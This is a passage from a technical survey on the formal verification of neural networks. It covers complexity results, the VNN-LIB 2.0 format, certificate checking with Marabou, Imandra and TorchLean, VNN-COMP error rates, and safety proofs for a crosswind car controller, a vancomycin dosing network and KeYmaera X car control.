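Proving that a property holds is the reverse problem, which Bollig classifies as coNP-complete. If a property fails, a kernel can confirm this by running the network on a single counterexample. If the property holds, there may be no comparably short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are right, then in every proof system there are true properties of ReLU networks whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. A better search method,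 human or AI, would not help with these, because the kernel would still have to check the whole proof. This is a worst-case result, and the properties of a network trained to steer a car may have much shorter proofs.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. For a more specific answer, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. The translation above turns n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs, and a standard lemma lets us assume that m is proportional to n. Under the hypothesis, verification would therefore take exponential time in the number of ReLUs.

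In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial factor times 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which is eventually smaller than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, and both companies formalized their results in Lean. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including the one just derived, are therefore no longer supported. The NP-completeness of network verification does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds.

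So far, the refutation changes nothing for practical verification. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. A faster 3-SAT algorithm also would not directly give a faster network verifier, because translating a network and its arithmetic into 3-SAT produces a larger problem, and even a modest increase in size can cancel the speedup.

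### Smooth activation functions

Linear inequalities cannot exactly describe networks that use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) or tanh, instead of ReLU. The natural language for describing these networks is real arithmetic with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked whether this language is decidable, and Bollig's notes from April 2026 list the question as open.

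*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). It proves that an algorithm that always decides verification questions for such networks exists if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer.

One direction is straightforward, because y = σ(z) is the same as y · (1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ, and similar equations describe the other functions. For the other direction, one has to express exponentials and products by means of networks. A formula may fix the output of a neuron and leave its input unknown, which makes the inverse functions σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ available. For r between 0 and 1,

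σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r) = ln r,

because σ⁻¹(r) = ln r − ln(1 − r), 2 tanh⁻¹(r) = ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r) and NLReLU(r) = ln(1 + r). For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) is already ln r. Reversing the logarithm gives the exponential function, and products of positive numbers follow from r · s = e^(ln r + ln s). The proof needs the activation functions in combination, so it does not show that networks with sigmoids alone are as hard.

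In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie answered Tarski's question conditionally, by proving that the language is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Verisig* (2018) applies this result to sigmoid networks. The conjecture is, roughly, that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations beyond those implied by the ordinary rules for exponents. Number theory matters here because an algorithm must recognize when two expressions are exactly equal. Computing them to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it never shows that they are equal.

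The problem does not arise when a property holds with some margin. If a network's output never exceeds 3.6 on a closed box, a verifier can prove a limit of 3.7 by dividing the box into small enough pieces and computing rigorous bounds on each. The corresponding problem with a fixed error tolerance is again NP-complete, as Isac and colleagues note. The open question therefore has little bearing on the properties engineers usually want.

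### Inputs of unlimited size

In all these results the number of inputs is fixed. But recurrent networks take sequences of any length, graph networks take graphs of any size, and transformers, the networks behind language models, are often studied with inputs of any length. A property that covers all input sizes can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether it holds.

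Bollig's notes prove this for recurrent networks, where the question is whether the network accepts at least one input sequence. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved a similar result for graph networks that classify whole graphs, and later, with Eric Alsmann, for transformer encoders. Such proofs generally rely on the fact that a long enough input can record the complete run of an arbitrary computer program, and the network can be built to accept that input only if every step follows from the previous one. An algorithm that could decide whether the network accepts any input could then also decide whether the program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

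Limits on size or precision can restore decidability. Sälzer and Lange proved this for graph networks that classify single nodes, provided the number of neighbors per node is bounded. With Alsmann, they proved it for transformer encoders with fixed-width arithmetic. A deployed language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so one could in principle check a fixed-network property by trying every input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4699 inputs of 1,000 tokens.

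### VNN-LIB 2.0

Most network verifiers read properties written in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It also did not define what its specifications meant, and it allowed only one network with one input list and one output list. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lays the foundations for a version without these defects.

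A query in VNN-LIB describes a counterexample. For the claim y ≤ 1 about the two-ReLU network, it looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The weights are in a separate file. If no input satisfies all the assertions, the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds.

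Properties that compare two runs declare the network twice. The next query describes a violation of monotonicity in the first input:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

This query is satisfiable because with A = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0 although the first input rises. The `equal-to` line also lets a verifier reuse results about one copy for the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification much faster. Another declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after its weights are rounded to save memory.

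All the standard properties fit into this format, and a query may also refer to values in hidden layers. Assertions can use addition, subtraction and multiplication, although a particular verifier may support only linear ones. Assertions cannot contain quantifiers, and the only quantifier in a query is the implicit "there is an input" at the front, so the format cannot express surjectivity. It also cannot express a property that covers inputs of every length, because each declaration fixes the number of inputs.

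The meaning of a query depends on the network file, which is normally in the ONNX format. ONNX has no formal semantics and changes from release to release, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any file format must provide, such as its number types and the function that each file represents. The type `real` in the queries above lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds its results. A query with the type `float32` concerns the rounded arithmetic.

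Roy and colleagues also formalized the standard in the proof assistant Agda. Agda checks that the grammar, typing rules and semantics together give every well-typed query one definite mathematical meaning, once a network theory is given. Developers can use the formalization to state and prove that a verifier or translation tool is correct. The formalization contains no such proof for any existing verifier, and it takes the meaning of ONNX files as given. A verifier's "unsatisfiable" result therefore still needs a separate check before it can count as a theorem.

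## Turning a network verifier's answer into a kernel-checked theorem

A network verifier that finds a counterexample can return it as evidence, but one that concludes a property holds usually returns only "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable". Accepting this answer means trusting a large program that does much of its arithmetic in rounded numbers, often on a graphics processor. Turning the answer into a theorem requires a certificate from the verifier and a proof that any valid certificate of this kind implies that the property holds.

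### Wrong answers in VNN-COMP

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives some idea of how often verifiers are wrong. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organizers ran 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Eight tools had at least one incorrect result. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, had one. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. The counts include missing counterexamples, so not every error is a false claim that a property holds.

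In another respect the counts may be too low, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, so a false "unsat" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks try to catch these errors. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof for network verification does.

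A verifier can have a good record even if its method is unsound. The entry SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, since the search may miss a violation. SobolBox still had only two incorrect results, against 559 questions solved.

Second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. It is hard to know whether to trust an AI-written verifier when its output is the only evidence, but a checked certificate makes that trust unnecessary.

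One could instead try to prove the verifier itself correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider this nearly infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Developers of general-purpose automatic provers had the same problem and chose to have their provers produce certificates.

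### Farkas' lemma

Take again the network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) with inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim that y ≤ 1. In the branch x₁ ≥ x₂ the output is x₁ − x₂, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

x₁ ≤ 1
−x₂ ≤ 0
−x₁ + x₂ < −1.

Adding the three lines gives 0 < 0, so this branch contains no counterexample. The same argument works in the other branch with the inputs swapped.

In general, we have to multiply each inequality by some nonnegative number before adding them. Here the multipliers are 1, 1 and 1, and this list is the certificate for the branch. Farkas' lemma states that a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when multiplying the inequalities by some nonnegative numbers and adding them gives a contradiction like 0 < 0 or 0 ≤ −1.

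One half of the lemma is easy. Any solution of the inequalities would also satisfy their sum, so if the sum is a contradiction, there is no solution. A checker relies only on this half. The harder half is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. This matters to whoever builds the verifier, because it guarantees that a certificate exists. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, can produce the multipliers as a by-product.

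### Marabou's proof trees

The verifier Marabou combines the simplex algorithm with case splits. In 2022, Omri Isac, Guy Katz and two co-authors extended it to produce certificates.

Marabou describes each ReLU by three variables: its input z, its output f, and the difference a = f − z, which is never negative. When the neuron is off, f = 0. When it is on, a = 0. Marabou can therefore express either case by changing a few bounds, without adding equations. For the two-ReLU network, the equations are

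x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0
x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
f₁ + f₂ − y = 0
f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0.

Since the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so do f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂. Marabou's bounds are inclusive, so suppose we ask whether y can be 1.1 or more.

Marabou could split on the first neuron. If it is off, then f₁ = 0, and the third equation is already impossible: its left side should be 0 but is at most 0 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. If the neuron is on, then a₁ = 0. Adding the first three equations and subtracting the last two leaves

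a₁ + a₂ − y = 0,

and again the left side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. The certificate is a small tree. Its root names the split, and its two leaves hold the multipliers (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1), one number per equation. Multipliers of equations may be negative, unlike those of inequalities. A harder question leads to a bigger tree, in which Marabou may also split the range of a single variable at some number k.

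### The Imandra checker

Isac and his co-authors wrote the first checker for these trees in C++. It used floating-point numbers, and nobody had proved its code correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a proof assistant that can run a program, prove theorems about it, and calculate with exact numbers.

An earlier version, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, call Imarabou, came with a proof of the Farkas part and of some facts about splits. The later version has a proof of the whole algorithm:

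if the checker accepts a tree for a query, then the query has no solution.

At each split, the checker confirms that the ReLU belongs to the query, computes the bounds for both cases and then checks the two subtrees. At each leaf, it forms the combination of equations and tests whether the bounds make it negative. The theorem's proof is by induction on the tree. For a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma, the only half that Desmartin and colleagues prove. For a split, it shows that every solution within the parent's bounds also lies within the bounds of at least one of the two cases. Imandra derived the form of the induction from the checker's code, but people had to supply many of the lemmas.

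This works the same way as the program that tests whether a number is prime. The induction, which is the higher-order step, is done once, in the proof of the general theorem, and each new network then requires only arithmetic. The software that executes the checker performs that arithmetic, so it belongs to the trusted base.

The theorem concerns the query, which consists of the equations, the bounds and the list of ReLUs. Marabou builds the query from the network file, using interval propagation to compute the starting bounds for the hidden neurons. A mistake at that stage would produce a correct certificate for the wrong query. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to cover the translation from Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications.

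The tests used two sets of questions, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the other about a controller that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted every certificate. The times are averages per question.

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Certificates checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
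| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second. It took between four and five times as long as Marabou's own search, which has to run anyway. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow. Better data structures might remove much of the slowdown.

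The test was easier because it left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more and ran Marabou without one of its main optimizations. This optimization tightens the bound on one variable of a ReLU as soon as another bound changes. For example, if z is at most 0.3, then f is too. These deductions are important for larger networks, but they do not follow from Farkas' lemma, so they need their own proofs. The Imandra checker can process them, but nobody has yet proved that part of it sound.

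### Certificates from bound propagation

The most successful tools in VNN-COMP rely mainly on bound propagation rather than the simplex algorithm. They run it on a graphics processor and combine it with case splits. TorchLean, the Lean framework of George and colleagues, also uses bound propagation.

CROWN, the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, uses linear bounds like those that proved y ≤ 1 for the two-ReLU network without a case split. At a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

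αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two end points. The lower line is valid for every α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The α that gives the best final bound depends on the rest of the network, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for a good value for each neuron. A checker can ignore this search and only has to confirm that each α lies between 0 and 1, then recalculate the resulting bounds.

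The "beta" in the name refers to case splits. According to *Verification* in TorchLean's documentation, a certificate records these splits by marking each ReLU 1 for always on, −1 for always off or 0 for undecided. If the ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 2, Lean rejects both 1 and −1. After a split restricts z to between 0.3 and 2, Lean accepts 1 and replaces the two lines with the exact rule ReLU(z) = z.

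### What Lean proves, recalculates and merely reads

TorchLean's strongest results are general theorems. For interval propagation, George and colleagues prove that if every input lies in its starting interval, then every node's value lies in the interval computed for that node. They use induction along the order in which the network computes its values, with a lemma for each kind of operation showing that correct input bounds give correct output bounds. TorchLean also has a corresponding theorem for the CROWN checker.

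The interval theorem covers only operations with such a lemma. The documentation lists addition, subtraction, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. The list omits convolution, which most image classifiers use, and softmax, which transformers need for attention. TorchLean can calculate bounds for some networks that use other operations, but it warns users not to treat these bounds as proved.

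For certificates that give bounds for every node, Lean goes through the network in order, recalculates each bound from the preceding ones and compares it with the outside tool's number in the file. It rejects the certificate if the two differ by more than a small tolerance, which is needed because the file stores rounded decimals.

Lean checks much less in the files that alpha-beta-CROWN exports after a search with case splits. Such a file lists the leaves, which are the final boxes into which the search divided the input region. For each leaf, it gives lower bounds on certain outputs and the thresholds they have to exceed. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that the file is consistent, that every leaf lies inside the overall box, and that every leaf marked as verified has a lower bound above its threshold. It does not check that the lower bounds are correct.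 If someone changed a lower bound from −5 to 5, Lean would accept the file. The documentation describes this as a trust boundary.

The leaves must also cover the whole input region, because a counterexample could otherwise lie in a part that no leaf covers. George and colleagues say that a checker for such certificates validates coverage, but the documentation does not list it among the checks for this file format. The exporting program computes the overall box as the smallest box around the leaves it exports, so the check that each leaf lies inside the box always succeeds for its files, even if leaves are missing.

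George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, stated in the VNN-COMP format. Lean's interval propagation proved none of them. Its CROWN-style bounds proved six in 22.6 seconds. Importing α values from outside reduced the time to 14.2 seconds but did not increase the number proved. An outside program that also optimized α proved 13, but Lean did not check its results. George and colleagues conclude that certificates would need better intermediate bounds or case splits in addition to imported α values.

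The six successes are not quite kernel-checked theorems either. For speed, these runs used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic the kernel cannot check. The results come from a compiled Lean program. The method it implements has a soundness proof, but the results also depend on the compiler and on floating-point rounding.

In another test, Lean certified 318 of 360 digit images against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, and the classifier labeled 349 of the 360 correctly. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. But this classifier is a single linear layer, so there was no ReLU to approximate.

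### Abstraction, direct proofs and checking single outputs

A verifier can also replace a large network with a smaller one whose outputs enclose those of the original. In 2025, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues proposed splitting the certificate for this method into two parts. One part proves the property for the small network, which existing methods such as Marabou's can do, and the other proves that the small network's outputs enclose the large one's. This could make certificates much shorter when a good small network exists.

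Other researchers work inside the proof assistant from the start. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell, whose work George and colleagues mention, built tools for importing trained networks into Isabelle and proving their safety or correctness there. This avoids a separate certificate format, but Isabelle's automation then has to do the search that Marabou or alpha-beta-CROWN would otherwise do.

Lean can still check individual outputs of a network that is far too large for any of these methods. TorchLean's documentation gives an example with WildDet3D, a model that finds objects in photographs and estimates their position in space. For one photograph, the model returns a description of the camera, a three-dimensional box around a cat and a two-dimensional box in the image. Lean recalculates where the three-dimensional box should appear in the image and checks that it lies in front of the camera and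 within the picture. A theorem guarantees that accepted results have these geometric properties. Lean accepted one version of the result and rejected a stricter one that used the model's own two-dimensional box. The check doesn't depend on the model's size, but it has to be repeated for every photograph and doesn't establish that the photograph contains a cat.

### How far certificates scale

The larger of the two networks in the Imandra test has 137 ReLUs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have been a benchmark since 2017, have 300 neurons each and are among the smaller networks in VNN-COMP. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN must have settled some of the 18 questions about VGG-16, because it scored 2,344 points across 24 benchmarks worth at most 100 each,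 and a zero on any of them would have limited it to 2,300. We can't tell from the total whether it found proofs or counterexamples. Even so, uncertified verifiers handle networks several orders of magnitude larger than any whose complete certificates a proof assistant has checked.

Part of this gap comes from missing proofs. Someone has to prove Marabou's ReLU deductions sound, add lemmas for convolution and softmax, and write and verify a faster checker. None of this requires new mathematics, and AI provers could probably do much of it.

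The size of the certificates is harder to change. In Marabou's format, every leaf of the tree has one multiplier per equation, and every ReLU contributes two equations. The network with 137 ReLUs therefore needs at least 274 numbers per leaf, so a tree with 1,000 leaves contains at least 274,000 numbers, or several megabytes of text written out in full. Checking a leaf can also involve every weight of the network, which for VGG-16 could mean at least 138 million exact multiplications.

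Certificates from bound propagation have a similar problem. If a certificate stores a lower and an upper linear expression for every neuron, each expression needs one coefficient per input. A network with 150,528 inputs would then need more than 300,000 coefficients for a single neuron. Case splits multiply the certificate's size, because each leaf needs its own bounds.

Finding a proof is sometimes the bigger obstacle, and a better certificate format would not help with that. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the questions about one of the six networks.

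VNN-COMP's organizers do not yet ask for certificates with "unsat" answers. They call this a longer-term goal and point to growing research on producing such certificates, including work by the developers of NeuralSAT.

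## Safety of a whole system that contains a network

A fixed-network property concerns a single evaluation of the network. A controller in a car runs repeatedly, and each output affects later inputs. A proof that the car never leaves the road must therefore connect the network's property to the car's motion and extend the conclusion to every later moment.

### Splitting the proof

Daggitt and colleagues write such a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is a model of the physical world. If Φ is the desired system property, they look for a property ψ of the network alone and prove

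ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ( ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f))) ).

ψ(N) is a first-order statement about one fixed network, so it can go to a network verifier.

The implication after "∀f" covers every function f that has the property ψ, without mentioning the network's weights. A person proves it in a proof assistant. The quantifier over functions is harmless. The higher-order step is the induction over time, for which someone has to find an invariant. If the engineers retrain or replace the network, only ψ(N) needs a new proof.

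The difficulty is choosing a ψ that is strong enough to imply Φ but weak enough for a trained network to satisfy. A network that violates ψ may still be safe, for instance because the inputs that cause the violation never occur.

### The car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues' main example is the car whose network requirement appeared earlier as an output range property. The road is 6 units wide, so the car's position p, measured from the middle, must stay between −3 and 3. At each time step the wind speed w changes by some amount d, the car moves, a sensor takes a reading s with an error e, and the network c adjusts the sideways velocity v. With a prime for each new value, the model is

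w′ = w + d′, where |d′| ≤ 1
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + e′, where |e′| ≤ 0.25
v′ = v + c(s′, s).

As before, ψ requires |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 when the new reading x₀ and the old reading x₁ are both within 3.25 of the middle. The expression 2x₀ − x₁ is the car's predicted next position if neither the wind nor the velocity changes. For example, a car that moved from 1 to 1.5 would next be at 2. The ideal velocity change is therefore −(2x₀ − x₁), which would bring the car back to the middle, and the network's output must differ from this value by less than 1.25.

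To see that this is accurate enough, follow the car for two steps. The position after the second step is

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = p′ + v + c(s′, s) + w′ + d″.

Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p + c(s′, s) + d″. Replacing each position by its reading minus the sensor error gives

p″ = ( c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s ) + d″ + e − 2e′.

The bracketed term is the network's error, which is below 1.25. The change in the wind adds at most 1, the old sensor error at most 0.25 and twice the new sensor error at most 0.5. The total is below 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 of the middle, so ψ applies again at the following step. The 1.25 limit is what remains of the 3 units after subtracting the wind and the sensor errors.

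For the induction, one needs an invariant that describes a single state of the system. "The car is on the road" is too weak, because a car at 2.9 with a high sideways velocity is on the road now and off it one step later. The following invariant works:

|p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2.

The sum p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind does not change. The invariant is that this sum stays below 2 in absolute value, so a wind change of at most 1 keeps the car within 3 of the middle of the road. After the step, the new sum is ( c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s ) + e − 2e′, which is again below 2 in absolute value. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air satisfies the invariant, and by induction it continues to do so after every step.

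Daggitt and colleagues proved this safety theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. The Agda proof is by induction on a list of observations, each consisting of a wind change and a sensor error. The list can have any length, so the theorem covers drives of any duration.

### One specification for several tools

The engineers need the property ψ in the training software, the network verifier and the proof assistant. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues point out in *Vehicle* that people usually write the property separately for each tool and then judge informally whether the versions agree. In their specification language, also called Vehicle, a user writes the property once, and a compiler turns it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou and a source file for the proof assistant.

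The versions can look quite different, mainly because networks usually work with rescaled inputs. The car's network receives (x + 4)/8 instead of a reading x, so that readings between −4 and 4 become numbers between 0 and 1. Vehicle converts the limit of 3.25 to 0.90625, and one of its two queries asks Marabou for rescaled inputs x₀ and x₁ and an output y with

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75.

In the original units, this means c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁ is −1.25 or less. The other query covers values of 1.25 or more. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ.

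### A controller for drug doses

The crosswind model moves in discrete steps, but Sirman, Conway and colleagues (*Vancomycert*, 2026) and Daggitt and colleagues describe a physical system that changes continuously. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

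Their model treats the body as a single volume of fluid. A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · ( e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt) ),

where V is the volume, kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. This contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The contributions of successive doses add up.

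The proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least t*. At the moment of a new dose, the contributions of all earlier doses are then past their peaks, so together they will never again exceed their current sum c. The total therefore stays below the limit if the new dose alone peaks at no more than C_safe − c. This gives the network property ψ:

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe.

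Despite the exponentials, ψ is linear in the dose, because t* is fixed for a given patient. In the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and C_safe is 30. With these values, the peak comes after about 0.25 time units, and C(f(c), t*) is about 0.0415 times the dose. With no drug in the blood, the network may give a dose of up to about 720. The exact factor is irrational, so Vehicle uses fractions slightly above and below the exponentials, and a Rocq library for numerical bounds proves that these fractions are valid bounds.

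The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output. Marabou confirmed the network's property for all clinically plausible inputs. The Rocq proof that ψ implies safety takes about 1,200 lines and uses derivatives to locate the peak and induction on the number of doses. This proof holds for all positive constants with kₐ ≠ kₑ, whereas Marabou's result holds only for the values in the query. A patient with different constants therefore needs another run of Marabou but no new Rocq proof.

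Marabou checked a slightly different form of ψ. To prove that a sum is at most C_safe, a verifier has to search for inputs where it is greater, but Marabou can search only for "greater than or equal". At c = C_safe even a dose of zero gives equality, so this search would always find a match, even for a safe network. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the property into two conditions. When c is at most 99% of C_safe, the predicted peak must be strictly below C_safe. When c is higher, the dose must be smaller than 0.001, and such doses count as zero. They report a Rocq proof that the two conditions together are sufficient. The theorem applies to a real device only if the device also rounds these doses to zero.

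The Rocq theorem also has two restrictions. The patient can start with some vancomycin in the blood, which affects the first dose, but the theorem's total includes only doses from the controller. The theorem also keeps temperature and white blood cell count at their starting values, although both change as the patient recovers. The same argument should work without these restrictions, but someone would have to state and prove the more general theorem.

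Another limitation is that the model's equation describes a drug taken by mouth, while hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The safety theorem also does not require the treatment to be effective, since a controller that never gave any drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

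### The network's property as an assumption

In both examples, a kernel has checked that ψ implies safety. No kernel has checked that the network satisfies ψ. For the car, the file that Vehicle generates for Rocq contains these two lines:

```
Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.
```

The first introduces the controller as an unknown function without weights, and the second makes ψ an axiom. The Imandra file also uses an axiom. In Agda, a macro calls Vehicle to check that Marabou has verified the property and that the network file has not changed, and Agda then accepts the property without a proof. The Isabelle file uses a locale, which is a named set of assumptions. Theorems inside it hold for every controller that satisfies ψ, so nothing unproved enters Isabelle's logic, but anyone who applies them to the actual car still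 has to trust Marabou's result that its controller satisfies ψ.

If Marabou were wrong about the network, the Rocq axiom would not lead to a contradiction, because some function satisfies ψ, for example x₁ − 2x₀ applied to the original readings. The safety theorem would still be correct, but it would not apply to the car.

The proof also depends on Vehicle's translation. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that a specification could mean different things in Vehicle and in a proof assistant, but consider the risk low because the language is small. The Rocq file printed in their appendix contains such a mismatch, because it defines the rescaled input as x + 4 / 8, without parentheses. Rocq divides before it adds, so this means x + 0.5 instead of (x + 4)/8. For a reading of 3.25, the network in the Rocq model receives 3.75, while the network that Marabou checked receives 0.90625. The files for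 the other three proof assistants have the correct formula. Rocq could not detect the error because the axiom is its only information about the controller.

Importing certificates would remove most of these dependencies. Daggitt and colleagues sketch how this could work in Isabelle. A user would define the actual network as a function, prove ψ for it from an imported certificate, and then apply the locale's theorems to it. The kernel would then have checked the complete argument for this network in this model of the world. Marabou would no longer be part of the trusted base, and a mistake like the missing parentheses would normally make the proof fail.

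This would require putting the weights into the proof assistant, which Vehicle deliberately avoids. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues say the largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. The dosing network has 192 hidden ReLUs, not many more than the 137 in the larger of the networks whose certificates the Imandra checker has handled. But that checker is in Imandra and the dosing proof is in Rocq, so someone would have to rebuild one of them in the other system. Imandra's standard libraries lack the exponentials and derivatives that the dosing proof needs.

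### Continuous motion in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion. Its logic, differential dynamic logic, includes a small programming language in which a differential equation can be a program step, alongside assignments, choices and loops.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a toy car at position p > 0. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses a velocity v, and the car must never reach 0. The user starts by verifying a control envelope, which is a rule that permits a whole range of actions. Here it permits every v with p + Tv > 0. No permitted velocity can bring the car to 0 within T seconds, so p > 0 is an invariant. A method called ModelPlex then derives the condition for a concrete controller. If the network chooses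 v at position p, the condition is

p > 0 → p + Tv > 0.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that any network that meets the derived condition throughout the invariant inherits the envelope's safety guarantee for unlimited time. The condition plays the role of ψ, which Vehicle's users have to find themselves. Here it is calculated from the envelope, although someone still has to supply the envelope and the invariant.

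Realistic conditions are often nonlinear. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Marabou accepts only linear properties, so Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, a verifier for properties with polynomials. It replaces the polynomials with linear approximations, runs an existing network verifier, and checks the resulting counterexamples against the original polynomials.

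NCubeV was used to check networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous piece of advice determines which network is used. For an intruding aircraft in level flight, NCubeV proved two of eight cases safe. In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one example, the network first tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

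Prebet and colleagues studied a car that follows another car on a highway. Their KeYmaera X proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. They then trained a network in a driving simulator, and NCubeV found 14,917 regions in which the network violated the condition derived from the proof. They trained a second network with the car in front braking hard more often. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard. A few of these crashes were artifacts of the simulator's coarse time steps.

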